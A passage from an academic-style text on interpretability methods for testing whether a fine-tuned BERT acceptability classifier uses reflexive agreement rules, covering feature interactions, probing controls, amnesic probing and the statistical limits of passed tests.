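The tests so far use only the classifier's answers, but a test can also examine how those answers depend on combinations of words. If a classifier matches "herself" with "aunt", changing both words should have an effect that the changes to each word alone do not explain.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compare several methods for measuring such effects, which they call FIDAMs (feature interaction detection and attribution methods). The simplest replaces words i and j with a neutral filler and records the change in the output v:

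Γᵢⱼ = v(x) − v(x without i and j)

A large value may be due to just one of the two words. Methods based on *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory, isolate the joint effect by also removing each word separately:

v(x) − v(x without i) − v(x without j) + v(x without i and j)

They then average this quantity over many versions of the sentence in which other words are missing too.

The researchers first tried the methods on small networks that had learned artificial languages perfectly, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. They knew which symbols had to interact in these languages. Some methods identified the right pairs every time, but only with a suitable filler.

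They then examined a RoBERTa-base classifier with an in-domain MCC of 0.697 on CoLA. An automatic parser linked each word to the word it depends on, such as an object to its verb. For each word, they ranked its interactions from weakest (0) to strongest (1) and noted the rank of its interaction with the word the parser had linked it to. In a nine-word sentence, the third-strongest interaction has a rank of 6/8, or 0.75. If the interactions were random, the average rank of the linked pairs would be about 0.5.

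Average ranks on CoLA ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, depending on the method and filler. The simplest method produced both extremes. It reached 0.76 with RoBERTa's padding token, which normally fills empty positions, and 0.49 with words drawn at random from a corpus. The classifier thus seems to combine grammatically linked words more than chance would predict, but the strength of this evidence depends on the filler, and no filler is obviously the right one. Fillers that worked badly on the brackets also worked well on CoLA, so a method that succeeds on an artificial language may not be reliable on English.

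The ranks also correlate only weakly (0.14) with the classifier's predictions of acceptability. Linked words are often neighbours, so a classifier that only noticed unlikely neighbouring words could also score above 0.5. The parse also leaves out the link that matters in the worked example, between "herself" and "aunt", because it attaches "herself" to "admires". To test the reflexive rule, a researcher would have to compare the interaction of "herself" and "aunt" directly with that of "herself" and "boys".

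### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can show that an encoder's vectors contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but not that the classifier uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. Yet a probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The results for the grammatical number of subjects and objects were similar.

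Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%. These networks were older and smaller than BERT, but the argument applies at least as much to an encoder with far more pretraining, which holds much information that no single task needs.

The probe may also learn the property itself instead of finding it in the vectors. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a check in which every word receives a random label that the probe can learn only by memorising words. A trustworthy probe does well on the real property and badly on the random labels, but popular probes did well on both. The probe's results also need to be compared with results from random features, because *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that probes can recover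 a good deal even from those. These checks test only whether the vectors hold the information, not whether the classifier uses it.

### Removing a feature

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the predictions change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with a series of linear probes. If a probe with weights w detects a property in the vector h, they subtract the part of h that lies in the direction of w:

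h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

Now w · h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer detect the property. The procedure trains another probe on the new vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common answer. It then passes the vectors on to the rest of the network.

Elazar and colleagues removed information from BERT's representations and measured the effect on its word prediction. One result shows the difference between holding information and using it. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But removing this information from the last layer barely changed BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with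 how much removing the information affected word prediction.

Removing anything from a vector can lower accuracy, so the method needs controls. One is to remove the same number of random directions. Another is to give the network the missing property back as an explicit label and retrain its final part. If accuracy recovers, it probably fell because that property was removed.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments and finds that the original method often fails the random control. It compares that method with two that remove fewer directions. One, mean projection, removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the others. The table gives BERT's accuracy in predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

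| Property removed | Original method | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of link to the parent word | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed word class | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad word class | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, the original method does less damage than random removal. The fall from 94.1% to 8.7% is therefore no evidence that BERT uses the links between words. The method applied 779 projections to vectors of only 768 numbers, which would ruin almost any prediction. Mean projection needed only 41, and its random control had hardly any effect, so the smaller fall to 79.5% is much better evidence that BERT uses those links.

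The same approach could test the reflexive rules, although these experiments concern word prediction, not acceptability. If the classifier relies on the nearest noun, removing that noun's number from one of the middle layers should reduce errors in the conflict cell. Removing the subject's number should instead reduce the accuracy of a classifier that follows the intended rule. The sentences used to find the two directions must vary the two numbers independently, or the researcher will remove both at once. Removing them only from the final vector would be a weak test, because the encoder may already have turned the comparison into an acceptability judgment by then.

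A negative result is hard to interpret even with good controls, because these methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, and the network may still have the information in another form. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers could often recover a property removed from an earlier one. Positive results are also uncertain, because a direction that encodes the subject's number may also encode something correlated with it.

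### What a passed test justifies

No finite test can establish that a classifier has learned the grammar of English, because other rules also fit any set of sentences used for training or testing. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues say that contrast sets, like ordinary test sets, have only negative predictive power, meaning that they can reveal a wrong rule but cannot confirm the right one.

Rules that rarely differ from the grammar are the hardest to exclude. If a rival gives the wrong label to a share d of the sentences that a researcher might have drawn, it passes a test of n independent sentences with a probability of

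(1 − d)ⁿ

On a test of 100 sentences, a rival criterion that is wrong 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance of getting every sentence right. That chance is 37% for a rival that is wrong 1% of the time and 90% for one that is wrong 0.1% of the time. A conflict cell is so effective because it contains only sentences that a particular rival gets wrong, which raises that rival's error rate to 100%. This works only for rivals that someone has thought of, and only for the kinds of sentences in the cell.

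Warstadt and Bowman argued in 2022 that a model's success on a test is more meaningful than a failure, because one success shows that the task is possible, while a failure can have many causes. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that this holds only if no unintended rule can pass the test. Their simple rules for BLiMP show that this condition often fails. The two positions are compatible, since a success becomes more meaningful with each plausible unintended rule that the test excludes.

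Passing a well-designed set of tests therefore justifies some limited conclusions. Rival criteria that would have failed the tests do not explain the classifier's answers on those sentences. Its error rate on further sentences of the same kind is probably low. If it makes no errors on 100 independent sentences, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 3%. If the test words and structures were new to the classifier, memorised sentences are an unlikely explanation, and if nearly all seeds pass, the result comes from the training method rather than one lucky run. Evidence from inside the model can then support the claim that the intended feature produces the answers. Together, these findings could justify saying that BERT, fine-tuned on CoLA with a given recipe, matches reflexives with the subject in clauses with one or two distracting nouns, but not extending the claim to "any" or to reflexives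 in untested constructions.
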